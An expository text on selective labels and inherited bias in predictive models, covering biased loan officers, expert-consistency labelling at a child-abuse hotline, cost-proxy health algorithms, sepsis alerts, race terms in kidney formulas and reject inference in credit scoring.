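Even with bias reversal, the disfavoured group can still score below the favoured one. Suppose the two halves of group B repay with probabilities 0.7 and 0.4, and the officer again approves only the better half. The outcome model scores the group 0.70, above its true average of 0.55 but below group A's 0.75. The theorem is about what happens as the officer's bias grows, and Rambachan and Roth don't take a position on whether the resulting scores are fair. The theorem also implies that when lenders deliberately relax the threshold for a group, a model trained on repayment will score the whole group lower, because the extra borrowers they approve are riskier.

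Leaving the group out of the model's inputs changes the result again. In the original example, nothing else in the files distinguishes A from B, so an outcome model would give everyone the same score of 0.80 (120 repayments out of 150 loans). In real files, other facts often reveal the group, as surname and birthplace did at St George's. The theorems still hold if these facts reveal the group perfectly, but Rambachan and Roth show that if they reveal it only partly, the gap between the groups' average scores can move in either direction.

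They also ran a simulation on records of New York's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, which included more than 350,000 searches. Bias here means searching African Americans on weaker grounds, so a more biased police force produces more data about them instead of less. The researchers withheld the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the final models, to stand in for unrecorded information. They then discarded searches whose predicted risk fell below a threshold, which was lower for African Americans, and varied the gap between the two thresholds.

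As the gap widened, the model trained to predict whether a search found contraband placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half of its predictions, while the models trained on the other two labels placed more. The simulation added artificial bias to real data, using the same threshold rule as the theory. It therefore supports the mathematics in a realistic data set, but it can't show that real officers are biased in this way.

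### How much depends on the assumptions

The officer in the model is prejudiced but well informed. However, $\tau$ can also stand for extra costs or a misperception, as long as the effect is the same as a higher threshold. Suppose the ordinary threshold is 0.6 and an unprejudiced officer wrongly takes 0.25 off the repayment probability of everyone in group B. This officer approves the same people as the prejudiced officer, so the reversal still happens. Rambachan and Roth also prove that it happens when the officer's estimates contain random error, provided that the error is unrelated to the outcome and the unrecorded information and has a suitable distribution, such as the normal distribution.

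Other mistaken beliefs can undo the result. If the officer can't tell which applicants in group B will repay and approves half of them at random, the approved borrowers repay at a rate of 0.75 and there is no reversal. If the officer mistakes shyness for dishonesty and approves the wrong half, they repay at a rate of 0.60. The outcome model then scores group B below group A, so the bank inherits a bias even though the model was trained on outcomes. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that stereotypes, or estimates noisier for one group than another, may lead to different conclusions.

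The theorems also assume that outcomes are recorded without bias. In policing, this assumption fails if officers plant evidence on African Americans or ignore evidence against whites. For a milder example, suppose a bank's staff let group A borrowers reschedule missed payments but record group B borrowers in the same position as defaulters, mislabeling one in five of the group B borrowers who eventually repay. Group B's score falls from 0.90 to 0.72, below group A's 0.75. A biased proxy label can do similar damage, as when a health system uses the cost of a patient's care to measure how ill the patient is.

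Finally, the reversal happens only if the officer knows something useful that isn't in the file. Without the interview, the officer would estimate 0.75 for everyone in group B. With a threshold of 0.8, the officer would then reject the whole group, and the bank would have no outcomes for it. With a threshold of 0.7, the officer would approve the whole group, and the model's score of 0.75 would be correct. Either way there is no reversal. Karelaia and Hogarth's results suggest that experts probably do have some information that isn't in the file.

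A bank can't easily tell from its own files whether the repayment rate among a group's borrowers holds for the whole group. Suppose half of group B got loans and 90 per cent of those borrowers repaid. A biased officer who picked the best half would produce those figures, and so would an officer who refused half of a group in which everyone repays with probability 0.9. A score of 0.90 for the whole group would be far too high in the first case but right in the second.

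### Learning from cases on which experts agree

De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, defend using past decisions as labels in some cases, despite the drawbacks. Their main example is a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which records about 15,000 calls a year. Call workers decide which reports a social worker should investigate. The county's model predicts whether the authorities will later remove the child from the home, but the workers look for any child at risk, and many of those children can be helped without leaving their families. A model trained only on removals may give such cases a low priority.

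Outcomes are also missing for cases that experts always decide the same way. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the example of defendants who are ineligible for bail, such as some people arrested for murder in New Hampshire. If judges detain all of them, a model trained on released defendants can only extrapolate to them. The usual statistical correction gives more weight to the kinds of people who seldom appear in the data, so it can't help with those who never appear. The only evidence available is then the judges' agreement, which may be good evidence if it comes from expertise.

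The 2021 method is to learn from the experts where they agree and from outcomes elsewhere:

1. Train a model to predict the experts' decision from the recorded facts.
2. Find the cases where it gives one decision a probability of at least 95 per cent.
3. Drop any case where that confidence depends on one or a few experts. Each call has only one worker, and different shifts get different kinds of calls, so one person's habits could pass for general agreement. To check, the researchers estimate how the prediction would change if each expert's cases counted for slightly more.
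4. Use the experts' decision as the label in the cases that remain, use the outcome as the label in all others, and train the final model on this mixture.

Step 2 also limits the problems unrecorded information can cause. If the file alone predicts the decision almost perfectly, anything the worker heard by phone but didn't record can rarely have changed the decision.

De-Arteaga and colleagues first tried the method on emergency-department records with 20 simulated experts. They wanted to predict whether a patient needed priority, but the outcome label recorded only hospital admission, so it missed some older patients and patients in severe pain. They scored each model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient who needs priority above one who doesn't (0.5 is chance). The outcome model scored 0.80. Models of the experts' decisions scored between 0.43 and 0.55, because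 the experts made many mistakes about younger patients without pain. The mixed-label model scored 0.86 in every version of this test, so it gained from the experts' sound judgments even when a model trained on all their decisions did worse than chance.

Using 46,544 real calls from Allegheny County, the researchers tested the models on two things they had not been trained to predict: whether the social worker found the report substantiated, and whether the family was offered services. Among the highest-scored quarter of investigated calls, the mixed-label model found considerably more cases of both kinds than the outcome model did, and was about as good at finding removals. These results cover only calls that workers chose to investigate. The social workers' findings are also professional judgments, so if social workers and call workers share a bias, a model that has learned that bias would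 look more accurate than it is.

The 2018 version used the experts' decisions only for calls they almost always declined to investigate. It made no difference to overall performance on the real hotline data, because there were few such calls and so few labels to add. It helped only when the researchers altered the data to create many more of these calls.

The method relies on agreement being a sign of knowledge. To see what happens when it isn't, De-Arteaga and colleagues gave their simulated experts various biases against women:

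| Simulated bias | Outcome model | Decision model | Mixed-label model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the experts turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.816 |
| All experts turn away 80 per cent of women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.807 |
| One expert sees 95 per cent of the women and turns them all away | 0.795 | 0.615 | 0.801 |
| All experts turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.602 |

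The method does slightly better than the outcome model under the first three biases, although the difference in the third row could be due to chance. When every expert turns away every woman, the method treats the prejudice as expertise and does far worse than the outcome model.

It is impossible to tell from the records alone whether experts agree because they are right. As a partial check, De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest measuring how much the gap between men's and women's selection rates changes when the mixed labels replace outcomes. The gap moved against women by 59 percentage points in the disastrous case, and by 10 to 21 points in the other three. A very large shift is therefore a warning, but a moderate one is hard to interpret because better labels can also change the gap. In the hotline data, 40.5 per cent of all calls involved a Black child, compared with 48.8 per cent of the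 quarter that the outcome model scored highest and 50.0 per cent of the mixed-label model's top quarter. The researchers take this as preliminary evidence that the new labels neither reduced nor increased racial disparities.

A less extreme bias than the one in the last row can also affect the labels, particularly where most applicants are rejected. Suppose that, among St George's applicants with a certain set of grades, the panel had rejected 90 per cent of those with European names and 96 per cent of the rest. With a 95 per cent cut-off, the method would label the first group using the exam results of the students who got in, most of whom presumably passed. For the second group, it would treat the panel's rejections as correct. The first group's labels would be mostly passes and the second group's almost all rejections, although the panel's rejection rates differed by only six percentage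 points.

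## Clinical tools that learn from what clinicians recorded and did

A model trained on patient outcomes can still copy clinicians' habits, because clinicians' decisions shape almost everything in a medical record. They decide which tests to run, enter the diagnoses and give the treatments. Someone also chose the formula that turns a blood result into a measure of kidney function. Clinicians' habits can therefore reach a model through its label, its inputs, or an old rule that shaped either one.

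### Cost in place of illness

Many US health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs, and use commercial software to find them. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used product that predicts each patient's medical costs in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Cost is a proxy label for illness that is easy to obtain from insurance claims. But it also depends on what clinicians did, since a patient who never sees a specialist has no specialist bills.

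The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software did not use race as an input, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions compared with 3.8 for White patients.

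Both results can be true because Black patients received less care than White patients for the same illness. With the same number of chronic conditions, their care cost $1,801 less a year. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

To see how much this mattered for the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The increase measures the size of the gap but doesn't predict what better software could achieve, because the swaps used illnesses recorded in the same year the software was meant to predict.

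A more realistic test was to train new models on the same data with different labels. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
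| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the group. But the group then accounted for about a quarter less of the spending, which matters to a health system that runs the programme partly to save money.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, without changing the inputs or training process. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

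Doctors had a large say in enrolment but corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. If the hospital had drawn patients at random from those with the same scores, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent.

The evidence suggests that Black patients did not cost less simply because they were less ill. The count of conditions is only partial evidence, because it treats mild and severe diabetes alike and includes only diagnosed conditions. The laboratory results are better evidence. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse control of blood sugar and more signs of kidney failure. If doctors also miss more illness in Black patients, the true gap is larger than the one in the records. The study provides much less evidence about why Black patients received less care. All of them had insurance, but distance, work, mistrust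 and discrimination could each have contributed.

### Depression according to the doctor and the patient

A diagnosis looks like a better label than a bill, but it is also a clinician's decision, and a model trained on decisions inherits their bias. Tonge and Adams (2026), in *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?*, tested how much the source of the diagnosis matters for depression. They used the records of 644,387 adults from a network of US community health centres and similar clinics, and trained one decision tree for each of three labels:

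- a depression code entered by a clinician;
- a score of 26 or 27 out of 27 on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire in which patients rate their own symptoms;
- both of these together.

Clinicians and patients often disagreed. Only 44.5 per cent of patients with those extreme questionnaire scores had a depression code. The trees also relied on different facts depending on the label. For the clinicians' label, the five most influential were an anxiety diagnosis, being White, being unmarried, smoking and being female. For the other two labels, the top five included younger age but not race or sex. Anxiety and being unmarried were in the top five for all three labels.

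It is plausible that the first tree learned whom clinicians tend to diagnose, but the two trees also predicted different severities of depression. The first predicted depression of any severity, as recorded by a code that about 19 per cent of the patients had. The second predicted only the most extreme cases, the 1.3 per cent with a score of 26 or 27. Facts that predict depression in general may not predict extreme cases. All the trees were weak, with AUCs between 0.62 and 0.64, and the ranking of inputs in a weak model can change easily.

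Tonge and Adams cite an experiment that addresses the rival explanation more directly. Doctors assessed simulated patients who probably had depression, and they were less certain of the diagnosis when the patient was Black. The patients were identical except for race, so a real difference in illness can't explain that result.

### Pain that the standard grade misses

A model trained on patients' reports of pain detected something in knee X-rays that radiologists' grades had missed. Radiologists grade knee arthritis on a scale that researchers developed decades ago in White British populations. Black patients report more pain than others with the same grade, and a common explanation is that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for example from stress.

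Researchers tested this by training a neural network to predict the patient's own pain score from the X-ray alone. They trained it on 2,877 people and tested it on another 1,295. In the test group, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. The gap was still 9.7 points among patients whom radiologists gave the same grade, but 6.1 among patients whom the network gave the same score. The grade therefore accounted for 9 per cent of the gap and the network's score for 43 per cent.

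A network trained to reproduce the radiologists' grades would have inherited their omission, however many X-rays it was trained on. Changing the label helped only because the X-rays contained the missing information. The choice of patients also mattered. When the team retrained the network without Black patients, it explained about 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did, compared with 4.9 times for training sets of the same size that included them.

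The network predicted pain better than the grade did even within racial groups, so it can't have relied only on recognising patients' race from the X-ray and predicting more pain for Black patients. But nobody knows which features of the knee it used, and it explained only 16 per cent of the variation in pain between people, compared with 10 per cent for the grade. More than half of the racial gap in pain remained unexplained, so causes outside the knee may still be important.

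### Reading the doctor's suspicion

Even if its labels are perfectly accurate, a model may learn mainly from what clinicians did. Suppose 1,000 people arrive at a hospital with chest pain. Doctors order a troponin test, which detects damage to the heart, for the 300 who worry them. Thirty of those 300 are having a heart attack, as are 7 of the other 700. A model whose only input is whether a doctor ordered the test can assign a risk of 10 per cent to the patients who were tested and 1 per cent to the rest.

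That model has an AUC of about 0.77, which looks respectable, but it gives the doctors no new information. It gives its lowest score to the seven patients they missed, so it repeats their error even though its label, a heart attack, is correct in every case.

In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) tested how well a model could perform with information of this kind. They used billing records for 42.9 million stays at 973 US hospitals. The records listed the tests, drugs and procedures that clinicians had ordered, but not the test results or other measurements of the patient. The researchers trained a neural network on the first day's charges and basic facts about the patient and the admission, then compared its performance with published results for models that had used full medical records, including notes, vital signs and laboratory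 results.

| Outcome | AUC from first-day charges | AUC from full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay (about a week or more) | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The model trained on charges achieved between 78 and 89 per cent of the full-record models' advantage over chance (an AUC of 0.5), even though the first day's charges sometimes covered very little time, such as half an hour for a patient who arrived at 11.30 at night.

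Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with similar scores may be relying on what clinicians already suspect, as reflected in their decisions. This can mislead clinicians. For example, a doctor orders a test because of a worrying possibility and is reassured by a normal result. A model that has learned mostly from orders may still report a high risk, and the doctor may look for a reason that doesn't exist.

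Their results give reason to suspect this of full-record models but don't prove it. Sick patients have abnormal measurements and also receive more tests, so both kinds of data contain much of the same information. A full-record model could reach 0.95 using blood pressure and laboratory results, without using the orders. The two sets of results also come from different hospitals, and the developers of the full-record models had tuned them to just two hospitals. A cleaner experiment would train models on the same patients with and without the orders. Researchers could also count only the predictions a model makes before the clinician acts.

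### Sepsis alerts before treatment begins

Researchers have counted predictions in this way for Epic Systems' software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic supplies electronic records to many US hospitals. Its first sepsis model, released in 2018, used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert about a possible infection gives them no new information.

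The first version of the Epic sepsis model did badly in independent tests. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) reports that at one large academic centre the model had an AUC of 0.63 and missed two thirds of patients with sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, which covered 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023, found a median warning time of zero minutes.

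Epic released a second version in 2022, and its results are much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 when they counted predictions made up to the moment the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was only slightly lower, from 0.80 to 0.90, when they counted only predictions made before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, meaning the first order for antibiotics, a culture (a test for infection) or lactate (a blood test used when sepsis is a concern). For the cases the model caught, the median warning before that first order was 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site.

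So the second version does not depend much on seeing those three orders. It could still pick up earlier signs of concern, since its inputs include other medications and procedures. The alerts were also live at all four health systems, so an alert may have prompted some of the orders, in which case the model would be credited with predicting a suspicion it had caused.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by running the second version on 198,494 encounters with its scores hidden from clinicians. Under the definition of sepsis that the model was trained to predict, the AUC did not fall when they kept only predictions made before orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only predictions made before the first lactate order.

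That fall could mean that the model relies on the lactate order or on whatever prompts it. But a second accuracy measure, which reflects how many alerts are correct, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. The restriction may also have changed the mix of patients, leaving a sicker group in which sepsis was more common and harder to pick out. The AUC was also 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, with no predictions removed.

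The definition of sepsis causes a deeper problem, because it keeps clinicians' orders in the label even when discarding late predictions removes them from the inputs. Both teams' main definition requires signs of organ failure and a suspected infection, and it counts an infection as suspected only if a clinician ordered cultures and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody notices is therefore labeled as not having it, and an alert for that patient counts as a false alarm. Even a prediction made hours before the first order is partly a prediction of which patients clinicians will suspect of infection.

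These AUCs are also a poor guide to the accuracy of any single alert, because they measure the model's performance over a patient's whole stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 across 31,951 hospitalisations when using each patient's highest score before sepsis began, and 0.62 when counting every prediction separately.

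### The race term in kidney formulas

Kidney function is hard to measure directly, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. More creatinine means a lower estimate. The first widely used formula, introduced in 1999, raised the estimate for Black patients. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* quotes the justification: "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons". If so, Black patients would have more creatinine in their blood than white patients with the same kidney function. A new formula in 2009 also raised Black patients' estimates, multiplying them by 1.159.

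Suppose a White patient and a Black patient have the same age, sex and creatinine, and the formula gives both an estimate of 55 before it applies the race term. The White patient's estimate stays at 55, which is below 60, the usual threshold for chronic kidney disease. The Black patient's estimate rises to 64, so the diagnosis may come later.

In 2021 a working group of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a formula for estimating kidney function without race, but the old estimates are still in the records. *Enhancing end-stage renal disease outcome prediction* used data from 2009 to 2018 to develop a model. It also tried the 2021 formula, but relied mainly on the 2009 one because doctors had based their decisions on it at the time. This is a sensible way to reconstruct past care, but it can also carry a retired rule into a new model.

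Whether the rule then affects the predictions depends on the label and the other inputs. If the label is the doctor's decision to refer a patient to a specialist, the model learns to refer Black patients later, as the doctors did. If the label is kidney failure and the inputs include race, the model can learn to undo the multiplication. If the inputs don't include race, the model makes the same prediction for the Black patient in the example as for an otherwise identical patient with an estimate of 64.

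All this is an inherited error only if the race term was wrong. If Black patients had better kidney function at the same creatinine level, removing the term would introduce an error. Mensah (2026), in *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment*, argues that the term raised the estimates artificially because race is a social category, not a biological one. That is a good reason to distrust a single multiplier for everyone called Black, but it doesn't show how accurate the multiplier was on average. To find that out, researchers have to measure kidney function directly, for example by timing how fast the body clears an injected substance. *Critical analysis of the estimated glomerular filtration rate* lists a 2012 Brazilian study that did this in 244 people, part of a body of work questioning the term in a population where most people have both European and African ancestry.

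Mensah was commenting on a comparison of the 2009 and 2021 formulas in 21,617 adults in Amsterdam. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* reports that the 2021 formula classified more people of African descent as having kidney disease, without improving diagnosis or prediction in the study population overall. Accuracy could still have changed for the people the race term affected without showing in the overall results, so this is only weak evidence either way.

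### Race in language models' answers

Language models are trained on text written before and after the 2021 change, so their training data includes both formulas. One can test whether a model still applies the race term by giving it the same case twice and changing only the patient's race.

McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, applied this design to psychiatric diagnosis. They gave ten versions of language models 1,152 short case descriptions that varied the patient's race, sex, income and other characteristics but kept the clinical details the same. When the description clearly fitted anorexia, the models diagnosed it almost every time. When the description was ambiguous, the diagnosis depended heavily on the patient's characteristics. The odds of a diagnosis of major depression were 6.1 times as high for Black patients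 as for White patients. If 20 per cent of White patients received that diagnosis, for example, about 60 per cent of Black patients would.

The models' odds of diagnosing anorexia in women were 0.43 times those for men, even though the symptoms were identical. Clinicians tend to miss anorexia in men, so the models haven't necessarily copied their bias. Anorexia is also more common in women, so the difference doesn't look like a reasonable use of base rates. The models may have learned from warnings about missed cases in men, or training may have introduced a new fault. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

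A test with the kidney formula would be easier to interpret, because the old formulas used exact multipliers for race. If a model's estimate for a Black patient is about 1.16 times its estimate for an otherwise identical White patient, it is probably using the 2009 formula. A ratio of about 1.21 would suggest the formula from 2000.

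## Blind spots in credit scoring: applicants who were never given a loan

A lender doesn't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid a loan. A hospital that sends a patient home without a test, by contrast, may learn later that the patient had a heart attack. If a lender has always refused a certain kind of applicant, a model trained on its records will still score those applicants, even though it has no evidence about whether they would repay.

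### From loan records to a score

A *scorecard* is a model that turns the facts about an applicant into a number of points. To build one, a lender takes past loans that are old enough to judge and labels each borrower good or bad. In the US, "bad" often means falling at least 90 days behind within two years. The lender then fits a model, traditionally a logistic regression, that estimates the probability $p$ that a borrower with the recorded facts $X$ will be good. The last step converts that probability into points:

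$$\text{score} = a_1 + a_2 \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The lender chooses the constants for convenience. Suppose it wants 600 points to mean 30 good borrowers for every bad one, and every 20 extra points to mean double the odds. Then $a_2 = 20/\ln 2$, or about 28.9, and an applicant with odds of 15 to 1 gets 580 points. The lender picks a cut-off, perhaps 580, and approves everyone who reaches it.

Lenders can observe repayment only for applicants they approved, so the model learns $P(Y=1 \mid X, S=1)$ rather than $P(Y=1 \mid X)$. Here $Y=1$ means that the applicant would repay, and $S=1$ means that the lender approved the loan. The lender then uses the new scorecard to decide who gets a loan, and those borrowers become the training data for the next scorecard.

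More data from approved loans doesn't necessarily remove this blind spot. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) simulated 500 rounds of applications, retraining a scorecard after each round on the loans it had approved. The scorecard improved as the loans accumulated, but it stayed worse than one trained on the outcomes of both approved and refused applicants. The share of bad borrowers among its approvals was 6 percentage points higher on average.

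### Three ways for outcomes to be missing

Statisticians distinguish three types of missing data, according to what determines which values are missing. In lending, the missing value is the outcome $Y$.

| Type | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | $P(S=1 \mid X,Y) = P(S=1)$ | The lender approves loans by lottery |
| Missing at random, given the record | $P(S=1 \mid X,Y) = P(S=1 \mid X)$ | The lender approves everyone with at least 580 points |
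| Missing not at random | $P(S=1 \mid X,Y) \neq P(S=1 \mid X)$ | A loan officer overrides the scorecard because of something that isn't in the data |

"Missing at random" means that among applicants with the same record, the lender's decision is unrelated to whether they would repay. The name is confusing, because a lender that follows a cut-off decides nothing at random.

A manual override breaks that condition. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of applicants with a County Court Judgment, a British court order to pay a debt, whom staff refuse even though their scores qualify them for a loan. Suppose 100 applicants have identical records in the data set and enough points for a loan. Twenty have a court judgment that the data set doesn't include, and each would repay with probability 0.4. The other 80 would each repay with probability 0.9. An officer looks up the judgments and refuses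 the 20.

On average, 80 of the 100 applicants would repay, and 72 of those 80 get a loan. Of the 20 who would default, only 8 get a loan. Approval is therefore correlated with repayment, even though the applicants' records are identical. The lender sees 72 repayments from 80 loans, so the new scorecard predicts a repayment rate of 90 per cent for all such applicants. If the lender then replaces the officer with the scorecard, all 100 applicants get a loan and the repayment rate drops to 80 per cent.

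The same thing can happen without an officer. If an old scorecard used a fact that privacy rules now forbid, the lender has to delete it from the data, and outcomes that were missing at random given the record become missing not at random. A lender that has always followed a documented scorecard and kept all its inputs can reasonably assume its outcomes are missing at random given the record. Other lenders usually can't tell whether theirs are, because they would need the facts they didn't record.

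### Guessing what refused applicants would have done

*Reject inference* means estimating how refused applicants would have repaid and using the estimates to build a scorecard. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lender that has money for only 500 loans.

| Score band | Applicants | Approved | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 400 | 400 | 380 |
| Middle | 400 | 100 | 80 |
| Low | 200 | 0 | unknown |

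If the lender ignores the refused applicants, it sees a repayment rate of 92 per cent (460 out of 500).

With a *hard cut-off*, the lender trains a model on the approved loans, applies it to the refused applicants and labels each one good or bad depending on whether their predicted probability of repaying is above a threshold. The lender then trains the final scorecard on all applicants. With a threshold of 75 per cent, all 300 refused applicants in the middle band are labelled good, although the band's repayment rate suggests that 60 of them would default. The method assumes that outcomes are missing at random given the record and that the first model is accurate for people unlike those it was trained on. If that model is wrong, the final scorecard is trained on incorrect labels.

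*Parcelling* avoids the all-or-nothing labels. The lender assumes a default rate for the refused applicants in each band and randomly labels that share of them bad. In the middle band, 20 per cent of approved borrowers defaulted. If the lender suspects that the refused applicants were riskier, it might assume 30 per cent, which makes 90 of them bad and 210 good. Parcelling can therefore handle outcomes that are missing not at random, but only if the lender guesses the right rate. The lender cannot tell from its records whether 30 per cent is closer to the truth than 25 or 60.

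*Reweighting* gives some approved borrowers more weight instead of adding guessed labels. The 100 approved borrowers in the middle band represent 400 applicants, so each counts four times. The estimated repayment rate for the top two bands together is then $(380 + 4 \times 80)/800$, or 87.5 per cent. This method also assumes that outcomes are missing at random given the record. In the court judgment example, the repayment rate among the 80 approved borrowers would still be 90 per cent, however much each one counted.

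When the assumption holds, reweighting may not be needed. Approved and refused applicants with the same record then repay at the same rate, so a logistic regression of the right form learns the correct probabilities from the approved ones alone. The weights help when the model is too simple to fit every band well, because they make it fit the typical applicant better. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) points out that they also make the results erratic when approval is rare. If the lender had approved only 2 of the 400 people in the middle band, each would count 200 times, and a single default would move the band's estimated repayment rate from 100 to 50 per cent.

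*Heckman's correction*, which the economist James Heckman published in 1979, is meant for outcomes that are missing not at random. It models the approval and the repayment together:

$$S = 1 \ \text{ if } \ z\gamma + u > 0 \qquad\qquad Y^* = x\beta + v$$

Here $z$ and $x$ are recorded facts, $Y^*$ is the applicant's tendency to repay, and $u$ and $v$ are the effects of everything unrecorded. If officers use valid private information, $u$ and $v$ have a positive correlation $\rho$. When both are normally distributed and $u$ has variance one, the average tendency among approved applicants is

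$$E[Y^* \mid x, z, S=1] = x\beta + \rho\,\sigma_v\,\lambda(z\gamma), \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{\phi(t)}{\Phi(t)}$$

where $\sigma_v$ is the standard deviation of $v$, and $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The term $\lambda$ measures how surprising the approval was. For someone whose record leads to approval 98 per cent of the time, it is about 0.05. For someone whose record leads to approval only 10 per cent of the time, it is about 1.75, because an approved applicant with such a record probably had something unrecorded in their favour. The lender estimates $\lambda$ from all the applications, includes it as an extra input when fitting the repayment model to approved loans, and leaves it out when scoring new applicants.

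The correction depends heavily on assuming a normal distribution. It works much better if some fact affects approval but not repayment, such as a branch running short of money one month. Without such a fact, $\lambda$ is just a function of inputs already in the repayment model, and the regression can hardly separate its effect from theirs. In simulations by Kozodoi and colleagues, the correction gave very poor predictions when the lender always followed its scorecard. It did better than their own method only when staff overrode more than about a fifth of decisions.

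Some lenders check how refused applicants repaid other debts, such as a credit card or a car loan from another company, instead of relying on a statistical guess. Barakova, Glennon and Palvia, in *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models*, examined this practice with a nationally representative sample of credit bureau records and found that ignoring refused applicants had a significant effect on forecast accuracy. Using other debts this way assumes that people treat different debts alike, and it can't help with applicants who have no other debts.

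### Where the lender approved nobody

None of these methods can recover the repayment rate in the example's low band. Reweighting divides by the probability of approval, $P(S=1 \mid X)$, which is zero there, so there are no approved applicants to give extra weight to. The same problem arises with defendants whom judges always detain. Reweighting needs every type of applicant to have some chance of approval, a condition called *positivity*, which De-Arteaga and colleagues argue seldom holds for selective labels.

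With the reweighted estimate for the other two bands, the repayment rate for all 1,000 applicants is 70 per cent if none of the 200 people in the low band would repay, and 90 per cent if all of them would. The lender's records fit every rate in that range equally well.

A scorecard will still predict a repayment rate for the low band, although the lender has no loans there to check it against. The prediction depends on the type of model. Repayment rates are 95 per cent in the high band and 80 per cent in the middle one. A logistic regression continues the trend, so if the bands are evenly spaced it predicts about 46 per cent for the low band. A model built from decision trees can't continue a trend beyond its training data, so it would group the low band with the middle band and predict about 80 per cent.

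The range of applicants missing from the training data can be large. In one of Kozodoi and colleagues' simulations, no approved applicant had a value between −3 and 1 on one feature, although applicants were most common in that range.

### A test with randomly approved loans

Most studies of reject inference test their methods on approved loans, which can't show whether a method works for the people the lender refused. Kozodoi and colleagues had data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applications at random, without scoring them, to see how the whole population of applicants repaid. The researchers also had 39,579 applications that Monedo had approved in the normal way and 18,047 that it had refused. Each application included 2,409 recorded facts, from income to the number of clicks on the website. A borrower counted as bad after missing payments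 for at least three consecutive months.

Of the borrowers approved in the normal way, 39 per cent were bad. Among those approved at random, 66 per cent were.

The researchers trained scorecards with each method and tested them on the random sample. The table shows the bad rate among the applicants each scorecard rated safest, averaged over approval rates from 20 to 40 per cent.

| Treatment of refused applicants in training | AUC | Bad rate |
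|---|---|---|
| Label them all bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Heckman-style model (bivariate probit) | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Hard cut-off | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Heckman's two-step correction | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Kozodoi and colleagues' method | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The established methods made little difference or did harm. Kozodoi and colleagues' method reduced the bad rate by 1.8 percentage points compared with ignoring refused applicants. It sets aside the refused applicants least like approved borrowers, because a model's predictions about them are unreliable, and those most like approved borrowers, because they add little information. A simple model then labels only the remaining cases it is most confident about, and a more powerful model learns from the enlarged data set. The process repeats until the results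 stop improving.

In simulations, the best scorecards used guessed labels for only about 3 to 9 per cent of the refused applicants. Labelling all of them made the training data look like the applicant population, but errors in the labels often outweighed the benefit.

### Testing on approved loans gives the wrong answer

Missing outcomes cause a bigger problem when a lender tests its scorecard. In the simulation, a test on approved loans predicted a bad rate of about 1 per cent, but the true rate among new applicants the scorecard would approve was about 21 per cent.

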